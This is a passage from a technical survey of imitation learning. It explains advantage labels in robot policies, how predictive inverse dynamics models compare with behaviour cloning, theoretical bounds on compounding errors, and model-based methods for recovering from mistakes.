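Recent robot systems are mostly conditioned on something other than a raw return. In *π∗0.6*, a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a value function, a network that estimates from the camera images how far the robot is from completing its task. They used it to calculate the advantage of each recorded action, which is how much better or worse things went after the action than the value function had predicted. During training, the robot's policy receives the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an additional input. At run time, it always receives "Advantage: positive".

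How much luck this removes depends on how the advantage is calculated. In the game, the value before the move is the player's average, $-1$. If the calculation subtracts this value from the actual payoff, a safe payment and a lucky 5 are both labeled positive, and the learner still gambles in 17% of its runs. If it instead uses each action's average payoff, only the safe action is labeled positive. Amin and colleagues add up the rewards over a stretch of recorded steps and use the value function for the rest. Their label averages out later luck but keeps the luck within the stretch. They acknowledge that estimating a value for each action would be better in principle, but found their simpler estimate very reliable.

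On the hardest tasks, which included folding varied laundry and making espresso, the full method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. It also did better than two other ways of training on the same robot data. But the full method added practice and human corrections as well as the new label, and neither of the other two methods conditioned on raw returns, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from removing luck.

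*GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) describes conditioning on such value signals as an emerging direction in robotics. *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (2026) applies a related idea to a robot that predicts video as well as actions. Its training data are labelled "Successful execution" or "Failed execution". At run time, the success label affects only the choice of action, and the video prediction uses the instruction without the label. The robot therefore doesn't start from a video predicted on the assumption of success, although its action can still reflect lucky successes in the recordings.

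Advantage labels also have drawbacks. *DistAL* (2026) found that they improved a robot policy's results overall but lowered its success rate from 77.8% to 64.0% when the layout of the scene changed, and from 76.6% to 65.6% when the wording of the instructions changed. A simpler reward led to almost the same losses, so they seem to come from using advantage labels with this dataset. The remedies for luck work in small games and are supported by proofs, but the robot experiments have not isolated the effect of luck well enough to show that the remedies solve the problem in practice.

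### Always taking the more popular route

A learner can also distort an expert's behaviour without aiming for a reward. As on the slippery row, a learner that always aims for the most likely outcome loses the expert's less common choices. If an expert walks around an obstacle on the left in 60% of runs and on the right in 40%, such a learner will always go left.

Both routes lead to the goal, so the success rate doesn't change, but the learner's behavior differs more from the expert's as runs get longer. If there are five such obstacles and the expert chooses independently at each, the expert goes left at all five in $0.6^5 \approx 8\%$ of runs, while the learner does so in every run.

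The most likely outcome also depends on how finely the predictor divides the possibilities. Suppose the expert uses two paths on the left equally often, one close to the obstacle and one far from it, but only one path on the right. A predictor of complete paths then gives each left path a probability of 30% and the right path 40%. The learner now always goes right, although the expert still goes left in 60% of runs.

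Engineers sometimes accept this loss of variety. *An Uncertainty-Weighted Decision Transformer for Navigation in Dense, Complex Driving Scenarios* (2025) describes a driving system that takes the most probable action, rather than drawing one at random, "for stability and performance". This makes sense if the less common actions are mistakes, such as braking too late 5% of the time. But if they are deliberate, as when an expert varies the route to avoid being predictable, the learner loses part of the skill.

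## Mazes and a video game with few demonstrations

With unlimited recordings, a learner that predicts first and one that copies actions end up with the same policy, so any advantage of predicting first must arise while data is limited. In practice, learners that predict first often need fewer demonstrations.

Limited data alone does not create one. Suppose both learners treat every state separately and estimate probabilities by counting. Let $n(s)$ be the number of times state $s$ occurs in the recordings, and let $n(s,a)$, $n(s,s')$ and $n(s,a,s')$ be the counts for its combinations with actions and next states. The predict-then-act learner chooses action $a$ with probability

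$$\sum_{s'} \frac{n(s,s')}{n(s)} \cdot \frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,s')} = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)},$$

which is also the clone's estimate. The two learners agree after ten recordings just as they do after a million. To do better, the one that predicts needs extra data or has to apply what it learned in one state to other states. An inverse model is well suited to this in a maze, where a step to the right looks the same everywhere, while the way out depends on the location.

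### The part of the action that the next state explains

In *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?*, Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) measured how much an inverse model gains from seeing the next state. Most of the team worked at Microsoft, whose web page for the project, *PIDM*, gives "predictive inverse dynamics models" as another name for world-action models.

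In their analysis an action is a number, and each learner outputs its single best guess. The best guess from the current state is the average action $E[a \mid s]$, with a mean squared error of $\mathrm{Var}(a \mid s)$. With the next state as well, the best guess is $E[a \mid s, s']$, and the error is the average of $\mathrm{Var}(a \mid s, s')$. The law of total variance links the two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a \mid s) = E_{s' \mid s}\big[\mathrm{Var}(a \mid s, s')\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{s' \mid s}\big(E[a \mid s, s']\big).$$

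Averaged over the expert's states, the last term is the gap between the two errors,

$$\Delta = E_s\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{s' \mid s}\big(E[a \mid s, s']\big)\Big] \ge 0.$$

It is the part of the variance in the expert's actions that the next state explains.

Suppose an expert on a row of cells goes left ($-1$) or right ($+1$) equally often. The clone's best guess is 0, with an error of 1. If every move goes the way the expert chose, the action can be read from the next state, so the inverse model has an error of 0 and the gap is $\Delta = 1$. If each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.2, the expert's average action is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ when the move is to the right and $-0.6$ when it is to the left. The gap is then $0.6^2 = 0.36$, and the inverse model has an error of 0.64. For an expert who always goes right, the gap is zero.

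These errors apply only when the inverse model sees the true next state, which is impossible at run time. If the learner instead draws an outcome from a perfect outcome predictor, then on the row without slips it goes left or right with equal probability, independently of the expert's choice. The two disagree half of the time, with a squared error of $2^2 = 4$, so the average error is 2, twice the clone's. In general, drawing an outcome this way gives an error of $\mathrm{Var}(a \mid s) + \Delta$, averaged over states, so the gap adds to the learner's error.

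Yet the learner with the larger error is the better imitator. It goes each way in half of its steps, as the expert does, while a clone that always outputs 0 never moves. A clone that learned the probabilities of the actions instead of their average would imitate the expert equally well. The gap therefore reflects how much less noise there is in the examples the inverse model learns from, not a better final policy.

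### What a wrong prediction costs

A learned predictor makes mistakes, and the inverse model then chooses an action for the wrong future. Schäfer and colleagues describe this as a trade between bias and variance. Under simplifying assumptions, a predict-then-act learner needs no more demonstrations than a clone if

$$b_{\text{predict}}^2 - b_{\text{clone}}^2 \le \Delta,$$

where each $b^2$ is the average squared distance between the action a learner outputs on average and the correct one. On the slippery row, with an unbiased clone, prediction may shift the action by up to 0.6 on a scale from $-1$ to $1$. For an expert who never varies, the gap leaves no room for such a shift.

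The January 2026 preprint describes bias as the drawback of prediction. The abstract of the final version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *When Does Predictive Inverse Dynamics Outperform Behavior Cloning?*, adds variance as a second drawback. The row shows why variance matters, since a perfect predictor has no bias but the outcome it draws still varies. The main experimental figures are the same in both abstracts.

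The preprint also converts the gap into a number of recordings. If both learners are unbiased and there is plenty of data, a clone needs at least about

$$1 + \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon - \mathrm{Var}(a \mid s)}$$

times as many recordings as an inverse model to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. On the slippery row with $\varepsilon = 1.1$, this is $1 + 0.36/0.1 = 4.6$. But the clone has to come within 0.1 of its lowest possible error, while the inverse model only has to come within 0.46 of its own. An inverse model with an error of 1.1 would also be useless, because always guessing 0 gives an error of 1. The formula therefore does not predict how many demonstrations a learner needs to perform a task well, which takes an experiment.

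### Four tasks on a flat map

Schäfer and colleagues built four navigation tasks in which an agent on a 2D map has to reach between 4 and 10 goals in a fixed order. The agent observes its own position, the goals' positions and which goals it has reached. Random noise disturbs every move. A person who was told to reach all the goals as fast as possible recorded 50 runs of each task with a gamepad.

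The team trained both learners on between 1 and 50 of these runs, including the recorded actions, using 20 random seeds. Neither learner had extra video. The networks had the same architecture, and the team tuned the clone's learning rate separately for each task. With enough data, cloning reached 95–99% of the goals and prediction 98–99%, as one would expect if both have the same target. They differed in how many demonstrations they needed. For a given share of the best performance, the table gives the number of demonstrations cloning needed divided by the number prediction needed.

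| Share of best performance | Four room | Zigzag | Maze | Multiroom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.25 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 95% | 4.0 | 1.33 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

These ratios are coarse because the team tested only eight training-set sizes (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 runs). A ratio of 4 could mean 20 runs against 5, when the true requirements could be anywhere between 10 and 20 runs for one and between 2 and 5 for the other.

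The outcome predictor used a lookup instead of a neural network. It found the recorded state closest to the agent's current one, among those with the same next goal, and returned the state that followed it in that recording. Its predictions were accurate enough for the inverse model to beat the clone.

To see where the gap arose, the team grouped similar states and estimated $\Delta$ for each group. $\Delta$ was largest around the goals, where the player's actions varied most. The team also gave the trained inverse models different future states and checked how their chosen actions changed. Near the goals, the actions pointed towards whichever future state was supplied. Elsewhere they hardly changed, so the inverse models behaved like clones.

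A further test fits the theory less well. The team replaced the person with a planning program that always takes the same action in the same state, which makes $\Delta$ zero. By the theorem, an inverse model should then have no advantage, but prediction's lead over cloning grew in Multiroom, the only task for which the team reports this comparison. Prediction reached 90% of the best performance with a fifth as many runs from the planner as it needed from the person. Cloning became less stable and did worse than on human data, even after more tuning.

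Schäfer and colleagues attribute the improvement to the lookup, which made smaller errors on the planner's more uniform paths, and suspect that the clone could not generalise from such a narrow set of states. The lookup may also have helped because it always returns a state on a recorded path, so when noise pushes the agent off that path, the inverse model receives a target that leads back to it. This benefit would come from having a target and would be separate from any effect of the variance in the expert's actions.

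### A half-minute tour of a video game

The team also tested the method in *Bleeding Edge*, a 3D video game, on a route of about 36 seconds with 11 milestones. The agent had to turn, climb a ramp, steer around a box, collect two health markers, strike a gong and then stand still. It worked from video at 30 frames per second, while the game ran on a remote server with unpredictable delays. A person recorded 30 demonstrations. For each number of demonstrations, the team trained five copies of each learner and ran each copy ten times. Two people familiar with the task scored the runs without knowing which learner had produced them.

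Prediction reached 87% of the milestones with 15 demonstrations, while cloning needed 25 to reach 81%. The headline figure of 66% more demonstrations comes from comparing 25 with 15, and again it depends on the sizes tested (5, 15, 20, 25 and 30). Microsoft's blog post about the project, *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models*, gives 85% for prediction and around 60% for cloning, both at 15 demonstrations.

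The predictor was even simpler than the one used on the maps. It picked one demonstration at random before training and, at each time step, returned the next state in that demonstration. It ignored what was on the screen, so it was not an outcome predictor in the usual sense. The agent in effect followed a recording, and the inverse model chose the actions to keep up with it. Replaying the recorded actions does not work here. According to the blog post, network delays soon put such a replay out of sync with the game, while the agent with the inverse model can correct its course.

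This predictor also gave the agent the time since the start, which the clone lacked. The clone saw only three frames covering one second of play. The blog post describes another route in the game on which the player goes straight up a ramp on the first visit and turns right on the second. The time distinguishes these visits, which may look the same in one second of video. The inverse model also trained on future states at several distances, from 1 to 26 frames ahead, which Schäfer and colleagues expected to improve how the network represents the picture. The experiment therefore compares two complete systems and does not isolate the effect of less variable actions.

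Prediction did not outperform cloning on a harder route that the team used to choose network sizes and learning rates. Cloning reached 88% and prediction 86%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Why an inverse model can be easier to learn

According to Morin and colleagues, an inverse model needs fewer labelled examples than a policy because it is often simpler and less random.

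They first show that errors in the inverse model don't grow when a learner uses it to act. Let $h^*$ be the exact inverse model for the expert's behaviour, $\hat h$ the learned one, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that combines $\hat h$ with a perfect outcome predictor. Averaged over the expert's states and transitions,

$$D(\pi_E \,\|\, \hat\pi) \le D(h^* \,\|\, \hat h),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With the outcome predictor fixed, the joint probabilities of actions and outcomes differ only through the inverse model, so their divergence is the right-hand side. Summing over the outcomes leaves the action probabilities, and discarding information in this way cannot increase a divergence.

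To show that inverse models can be simpler than policies, they generated mazes of 10 by 10, 20 by 20 and 50 by 50 cells and an expert who solves them. Because the expert never walks into a wall, subtracting its current position from the next one reveals the action. A step to the right gives $(1,0)$ and a step up gives $(0,1)$. A linear model can score each action by how well this difference matches the action's direction. For $(1,0)$, "right" scores 1, "up" and "down" score 0, and "left" scores $-1$. This rule works in every cell of every maze. No comparably simple rule gives the way out from a position, so the clone more or less has to memorise the route.

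With enough labelled examples, a linear inverse model chose the right action in every cell, while a linear clone never did. A clone with five hidden layers eventually got every cell right, but it needed more examples than the linear inverse model, and the gap grew with maze size. Even when both learners used the larger network, the inverse model did better with few examples, although it has twice as many inputs. Morin and colleagues suggest that training tends to favour simple functions among those that fit the data, which helps only if the correct function is simple. Results were similar when the input was pictures of the maze instead of coordinates, though the inverse model's advantage with the larger networks was smaller.

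In these tests, the learner received the true next state from a perfect outcome predictor, so it did not have to work out which way to go, the difficult part of solving a maze. The learner's accuracy was therefore just the accuracy of the inverse model.

The same split between the predictor and the inverse model appeared when the goal changed from run to run. A clone without the goal as an input could not produce the right actions, even after training on every transition. The inverse model didn't need the goal, because the perfect predictor's output already reflected it, and the inverse model learned fastest without the goal as an input.

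### When the agent sometimes stands still

In a variant of the largest maze, the agent stays in place with probability $p$, whatever action it takes. When it doesn't move, its position gives no information about the action, so the exact inverse model must rely on the expert's policy, which is not linear. A linear inverse model still did well as long as $p$ was below 1.

Suppose the linear model assigns equal probability to the four actions after a stall and identifies the action with certainty after a successful move. Averaged over the predicted outcomes, the expert's action then has probability $(1-p) + p/4$, and each of the others has $p/4$. The expert's action is therefore the most probable whenever $p < 1$. For $p = 0.4$, its probability is 0.7. The test counted the most probable action, so the learner would get a perfect score, but it would choose wrongly 30% of the time if it sampled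 its actions from these probabilities. At $p = 1$ every transition is a stall, and the inverse model performed no better than the clone.

Morin and colleagues tested their claim about randomness on an open grid of 20 by 20 cells. The expert travels from the top left corner to the bottom right, going right with a fixed probability and otherwise down until it reaches an edge. All such routes take 38 steps. They recorded 26 runs and kept the actions for only some of the 988 transitions. Here they had no perfect predictor. They used the inverse model to fill in the missing actions, then trained a clone on the result. A learner succeeded only if it arrived within 38 steps, so it failed if it wasted even one move.

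With few labels, ordinary cloning succeeded less often as the expert became more random, while the success rate of the method with inferred actions fell much less. In this grid, the action can always be inferred from the transition, however random the expert is. Every run contains 19 steps right and 19 down, so ten randomly chosen labels have about a 99.8% chance of including both, and one example of each is enough for a simple inverse model. A clone trained on the same ten labels sees what the expert did in at most ten cells.

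But an expert who chooses more randomly also visits more cells, so the experiment changes both the randomness and the number of labels the clone gets for each cell. Having fewer labels per cell would hurt the clone even if the randomness itself did no harm.

### What video without actions adds

This method fills in missing actions as *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* does, but its inverse model learns from a few labelled expert recordings instead of the learner's own trials. Morin and colleagues trace this version to Baker and colleagues, who used it in 2022 for the video game Minecraft. Baker's team trained the inverse model on paid players' recordings, which included their actions, and then used it to label gameplay videos from the internet.

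With unlimited video from the expert, a clone trained on inferred actions and a predict-then-act policy learn the same action probabilities, $\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\, \hat h(a \mid s, s')$. The clone averages over next states during training, while the predict-then-act policy samples a next state each time it acts. A policy can therefore benefit from the video without predicting next states at run time.

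Schäfer and colleagues point out that recordings of other tasks in the same environment can also improve the inverse model, if they include the actions. Recordings of unskilled players can help too, but only if the inverse model looks just one step ahead, because over several steps an action's outcome also depends on the player's later actions. Even one step ahead, such data can bias the inverse model where outcomes are ambiguous, as on the slippery row.

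Morin and colleagues tested labelling on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games, with 2.6 million transitions from which they had removed the actions. In 9 games, labelling beat ordinary cloning by "a few orders of magnitude", apparently measured by the number of labelled transitions needed for a similar score. In the other 7, it helped modestly or not at all.

They sorted the games by how movement works. In nine games, the agent moves only when the player makes it move. In the other seven, momentum, gravity or moving platforms also move it, so a change in position is weaker evidence of which button the player pressed. The average advantage was larger in the first group. They also estimated each model's uncertainty. The inverse model was less uncertain than the clone in all 16 games, and its advantage tended to be larger where the difference in uncertainty was larger.

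A comparison of two ways to use scarce labels supports the same explanation. LAPO, a method by Schmidt and Jiang, learns codes for the actions in unlabelled video, trains a policy to output these codes, and uses the labelled data to translate the policy's output into real actions. In LAPO+, Morin and colleagues instead translate the codes that the inverse model assigns to transitions, then train a policy on the translated actions, which consistently worked better. Both methods often far outperformed methods without such codes when there were few labels, but tended to fall behind them when there were many.

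The team also tried two simulated robotics benchmarks, with actions for only about 5% of the demonstrations. In Push-T, a round tool pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. LIBERO-10 has ten longer tasks for a robot arm. All the networks, including the clone's, first learned to predict video of these tasks, so the clone benefited from the video too. Methods with an inverse model still did better in most settings, and by an especially large margin in Push-T. An action in Push-T is the tool's position, which the inverse model can get directly from the next picture.

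Morin and colleagues trained one of the networks to predict video, infer actions from transitions and output actions directly, so they could compare two ways of choosing actions with the same network. Predicting the next pictures and then inferring the action worked at least as well as outputting the action directly. They repeated the training only three times, so small differences may be due to chance.

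### When cloning should win

All of these advantages depend on the inverse model being easy to learn. Robertson and Walter point out that it may be harder to learn than the policy, and recommend starting with ordinary cloning in that case. For example, an expert might always push a block towards the middle of a table, but the block slides an unpredictable distance and sometimes bounces off the edge. A clone only has to learn which side of the middle the block is on, while a learner that predicts outcomes has to model the sliding and then work out which push caused it.

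In *Adversarial Active Exploration for Inverse Dynamics Model Learning* (2018), a simulated robot arm had to learn several tasks, including sliding an object. None of the methods learned a successful inverse model for the sliding task, not even the one trained on expert demonstrations. The paper attributes this failure to factors that partly determined the result but that the robot could not observe.

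Predicting further ahead also makes errors larger. In all four map tasks, the lookup was most accurate one step ahead, and its errors grew as the future states varied more. Schäfer and colleagues usually got the best results at run time by predicting only a short way ahead, even when they had trained the inverse model on longer predictions.

Cloning should also do better when the expert varies little, since the next state then adds little information about the action beyond what the current state gives. The evidence for this is mixed, because prediction looked better on the planner's data, and the inverse model did better on the deterministic maze expert because it was simpler. Low variation removes only one of prediction's possible advantages. The case for cloning is strongest when the expert varies little, the expert's rule is simple, and the outcomes are hard to predict. Cloning is also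 generally faster at run time, because it doesn't generate a picture before acting.

### Cells without labels and cells without demonstrations

The mazes did test the learners in cells that had no labelled example. The inverse model could handle such a cell because a step to the right looks the same there as in other cells, but the perfect predictor supplied the direction. In a real unseen state, the learner would have to predict the direction itself. The other tests by Morin and colleagues used unlabelled recordings of the same expert doing the same tasks, so the video showed states that this expert visits. The large video models that some robots now use might predict correctly beyond those states, but neither team tested one on unseen states.

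On the four maps, noise pushed the agent slightly off the recorded paths, but the walls and goals stayed the same. Schäfer and colleagues did not place the agent in a room the player had never entered. Their theorems, like Yu's, cover only states that can occur in the demonstrations.

The lookup shows how such a prediction can go wrong. Suppose the block on the small board is in the second column of the bottom row, where the expert never worked. The closest recorded state has the block one cell higher, in the middle row, and from there the expert moved it to the third column. The lookup would return that position, which is one cell right and one cell up from the block's actual position. The linear inverse model from the mazes would score "right" and "up" equally.

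## Leaving the demonstrated path, with and without a model of consequences

On the small board, two experts can produce identical recordings and still differ in what they would do in the bottom row, which neither of them enters. Suppose Anna always pushes right, and Ben does too, except that in the bottom row he would push up to get the block out. Collecting more recordings would not help us distinguish them.

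A learning method uses only the recordings, so it learns the same policy from Anna's as from Ben's. If that policy pushes right in the bottom row with probability $p$, it matches Anna there with probability $p$ and Ben with probability at most $1-p$. It therefore matches at least one of them no more than half of the time. Predicting outcomes doesn't help, because the correct outcome also depends on the expert. A perfect forward model doesn't help either, because a push has the same effect whichever expert is being imitated.

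The learner needs an assumption about how the expert's behaviour extends beyond the recordings. Assuming that the expert treats all rows alike leads to Anna's policy, while assuming that the expert brings a stray block back to the usual rows leads to Ben's. Any network that outputs an action in the bottom row relies on some such assumption, even if nobody wrote it down, because its design and training favour some ways of extending the data over others.

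### How a small error can ruin a run

The bottom row matters because one wrong push from the middle row takes the learner there. Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much such errors can reduce a behaviour-cloning policy's performance. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a short version of the argument.

Let a run have $H$ steps, each worth a reward of up to 1, and let the expert be deterministic. In states that the expert visits, the learner chooses a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, it is lost after its first mistake and earns nothing more. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs the remaining $H-t+1$ steps, so the average loss is

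$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1) \le \min\{H, \varepsilon H^2\}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the learner loses 0.055 steps on average in a run of 10 steps and 4.9 in a run of 100, about 90 times as many. A learner that got back on course immediately after each mistake would lose only $\varepsilon H = 0.1$ steps out of 100. A learner can therefore be highly accurate at single steps and still fail many runs, as happened in the 2017 robot experiment.

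Ross and Bagnell gave an example in which the loss grows quadratically, but only for a learner that makes mistakes at a fixed rate. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning would imitate the expert in that example perfectly after a single recording. The example therefore doesn't show how many recordings a learner needs, or whether a better method could avoid the quadratic growth.

### When the learner knows what its actions do

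Rajaraman and colleagues answered both questions for environments with a finite number of states, $|S|$, where the expert may follow a different rule at every time step. Given $N$ recorded runs of a deterministic expert, cloning falls short of the expert's total reward by at most about $|S|H^2/N$. No method can guarantee a smaller loss, apart from constant factors. In the hardest environments, some states are missing from the recordings. The learner has no data there on what the expert would do or what its own actions will do, and a wrong choice can lose the reward for the rest of the run.

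The limit is lower if the learner knows the starting probabilities and the exact effects of every action, which amounts to having a perfect forward model. Rajaraman and colleagues designed a method for this case called MIMIC-MD. It copies the expert exactly in states that the recordings contain. For the remaining states, it uses the known effects to look for a policy whose runs resemble the recorded ones as closely as possible. Its loss is at most about

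$$\min\left\{ H\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{N}},\; \frac{|S|H^{3/2}}{N} \right\},$$

and no method can guarantee less than about $|S|H/N$.

For a board of 15 cells, runs of 100 steps and 10,000 recordings, the limit is 15 without the forward model and 1.5 with it, ignoring constant factors. The forward model helps because the learner can choose actions by where they lead in states missing from the recordings, even though the model contains no information about what the expert would do there. The improvement applies only to deterministic experts. For stochastic experts, the team's best guarantee is the same with or without the model.

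### One rule for the whole run

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary cloning often does much better than these limits suggest. They assume that the learner chooses from a finite set of policies, $\Pi$, which includes the expert's. It picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable, as most cloning programs do. If the expert is deterministic and a run's total reward is at most $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss after $n$ recordings is at most

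$$\frac{8R \ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a reward of up to 1 per step, $R = H$, so the loss grows only linearly with the length of the run as long as $\Pi$ doesn't grow too. On the board, $4^{15}$ deterministic policies use the same rule at every step. For $H = 100$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit on the loss is about 2. If the rule can change at every step, there are $4^{1500}$ policies, and the limit is 167, more than the highest possible reward. The number of policies then grows so quickly with $H$ that the loss is quadratic in $H$ again, which agrees with Rajaraman and colleagues.

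The proof is based on whole runs instead of single steps. If the learner and the expert start in the same state and meet the same random events, they visit the same states until they first disagree. The probability of a disagreement during a run is therefore the same whichever of them is acting. If that probability is 2%, the learner loses at most 2% of the total reward, even if it earns nothing after the disagreement.

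When one rule covers every step, this probability shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and doesn't grow with $H$. A longer recording contains more examples of the same rule, so the error per step falls as the run gets longer. The learner still hasn't learned what to do in the bottom row, but it ends up there less often.

Foster and colleagues tested this with a simulated walking body and the video game *BeamRider*. The learner's loss relative to the total reward didn't grow with the length of the run, and in the game it fell slightly. But for stochastic experts, the number of recordings needed can still grow with $H^2$, even when one rule covers every step. Fewer are enough if the expert's random choices have little effect on the reward.

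### Actions that are always slightly wrong

A learner that outputs a steering angle will almost always be slightly off, whereas one that chooses among four possible pushes can match the expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that these small errors can grow exponentially, even in an environment that seems forgiving.

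In some tasks, the environment and the expert are deterministic and smooth, meaning that small changes have only small immediate effects, and disturbances die out exponentially whether or not the expert acts. A learner that has only recordings of the expert doesn't know the effects of actions. If its policy is also smooth and deterministic, its error when it acts can exceed its error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the task length $H$.

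A learner's own reactions can make a stable system unstable. Suppose a deviation shrinks by 10% per step when the expert is in control but grows by 10% per step when the learner is. Under the learner's control, a deviation of 0.001 will reach about 13.8 after 100 steps.

The proof uses two environments, each with its own expert, and recordings too limited for the learner to tell which environment it is in. Each expert keeps their own environment stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would keep both stable but would not imitate either expert. A learner that imitates the recordings closely therefore destabilises one of the environments. According to Simchowitz and colleagues, a learner that knew the effects of its actions could avoid the problem, though the necessary computation might be impractical.

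The result has exceptions. Plain cloning works if the recordings cover a wide enough range of states around the expert's path. A more complex policy can also help, such as one that commits to several actions at a time or one whose randomness depends on the state. In a simulation of one of the difficult environments, plain cloning drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing random noise, did better, and it improved further when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. Over a long run, however, doing nothing worked better than any of the learned policies. If the environment itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid the exponential growth.

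These results differ because they rest on different assumptions. The last column of the table lists what it takes, in the worst case, to keep the total loss constant as runs get longer.

| Result | Assumptions | Requirement as $H$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | deterministic expert, fixed error rate per step, no recovery | error rate falls as $1/H^2$ |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, effects of actions unknown | finite number of states, rule may change at every step | recordings grow as $H^2$ |
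| Rajaraman and colleagues, effects of actions known | the same, with a deterministic expert | recordings grow as $H^{3/2}$ at most |
| Foster and colleagues, deterministic expert | one rule for all steps, which the learner can represent | recordings grow as $H$ |
| Foster and colleagues, stochastic expert | the same | recordings grow as $H^2$ |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | continuous actions, smooth deterministic expert and learner, effects of actions unknown | error on the expert's states shrinks exponentially |

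### Finding the way back

Suppose a wrong push has moved the block into the bottom row. A learner with a forward model can compare the four pushes and find that "up" returns the block to the middle row, where the recordings show what to do next. A clone can't make this comparison because it doesn't predict where each push would lead.

The learner has done the right thing if it is imitating Ben, but not if it is imitating Anna, who would have left the block in the bottom row and pushed it right. The learner can use the forward model to work out how to return to the demonstrated states, but by choosing to return, it assumes that the expert would do the same.

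It is often reasonable to assume that the demonstrator would return to the nearest demonstrated state. If a car has drifted half a metre from the middle of its lane, almost any driver would steer back. But suppose every recording shows the driver leaving the motorway at a certain exit, and the learner has just missed it. The nearest demonstrated state is now a few metres behind the car. An accurate forward model will predict that reversing leads back to it, but a sensible driver would continue to the next exit. The predictions may be equally accurate in both cases, so improving them would not help the learner distinguish the two.

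### Practising inside a learned model

Recovery is something a learner can practise. One early system, DeMoss, Duckworth and colleagues' *DITTO* (2023), does this entirely inside a learned forward model. The model compresses each picture from a video game into a list of numbers and predicts how an action will change the list. The learner starts from a moment in an expert's recording and plays 15 steps in the model. At each step it receives the reward

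$$r = \frac{z_E \cdot z_L}{\max(\|z_E\|, \|z_L\|)^2},$$

where $z_E$ and $z_L$ are the lists for the expert and the learner at the same point in the run. The reward is 1 if the lists are equal and lower otherwise. After a mistake, the learner can still earn good rewards by returning to the expert's path, so it learns to do so.

DeMoss and colleagues tested the method on five Atari games, using 4 to 1,000 expert episodes. It matched or exceeded the expert's average score in all five and did at least as well as cloning and the other methods they tried. But in two of the games, most methods reached the expert's level with only four episodes, so those games provide little evidence about recovery.

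The learner didn't play the real games during training, but the forward model needed 1,000 episodes from a pre-trained game-playing policy, many more than the smallest sets of demonstrations. Episodes from a much weaker player produced a model that was about as useful. For learning the effects of actions, the range of states in the recordings seems to matter more than the player's skill.

Practising in a model also means that errors in the model affect the policy. DeMoss and colleagues cite a limit on the resulting loss, which contains the term

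$$\alpha\, \frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the model's largest error over all states and actions, measured as a total variation distance, $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward per step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards. For $\alpha = 0.001$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the term is 10, out of a maximum total reward of 100. Since $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the length of the run, the term again grows with the square of that length, but it depends on the model's error instead of the policy's.

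### Correcting a clone before it acts

*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) presents SAILOR, which uses its forward model while the robot is working. A cloned diffusion policy first proposes the next eight actions. The system tries 256 variations of this plan in the forward model, keeps the best and varies them again, for six rounds in total. It scores each variation by how closely the predicted states resemble the expert's, using one network for the next few steps and another for later steps. The robot then carries out the first action of the corrected plan, and the process repeats.

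SAILOR succeeded more often than the cloned policy on all 12 simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or putting a can in the correct bin, with every number of demonstrations tested, from 1 to 100. On three tasks, the cloned policy was also given up to 200 demonstrations, but its success rate levelled off below SAILOR's.

SAILOR had much more experience than the clone in this comparison. It practised for 100,000 to 500,000 steps in each task's environment, while the clone had only the demonstrations. For the can task, 500,000 steps equal 2,500 full-length runs, compared with at most 20 demonstrations. The results show that such practice can replace further demonstrations, but not that a forward model recovers better than a clone given the same data.

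The forward model reduced the amount of practice needed. A method that learned from a similar score but had no forward model did worse, even with five times as many environment steps. Some of SAILOR's success may also come from avoiding mistakes instead of recovering from them. In one demonstration, the team let the clone fail, returned the robot to a point where failure was not yet certain, and had SAILOR complete the task from there.

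*A Model-Based Approach to Imitation Learning through Multi-Step Predictions* (Balim, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids extra practice by assuming that the learner already knows the effects of its actions. It trains a policy together with predictors that estimate, from a recorded state, where the policy will have taken the system after one step, two steps and so on. Training penalises actions and predicted states that differ from the expert's, as well as predictions that contradict the known effects of the actions. The policy therefore learns from the consequences of its errors over several steps, whereas cloning treats each step separately.

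Balim and colleagues tested the method on balancing a pendulum, with 50 recordings of 100 steps each. The largest distance between the learner's path and the expert's during a run averaged 0.192 for cloning and 0.167 for the new method, a reduction of 13%. When they added noise to the measurements, the figures were 0.262 and 0.213, a reduction of 19%. These are modest gains for a learner with perfect knowledge of the system. They also report that the method beat cloning in almost all tests on four other simulated systems, including a walking body. The method doesn't need new trials or new answers from the expert, but it does need an exact description of how the system responds, which is available for few real robots.

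### A driving simulator anchored in the future

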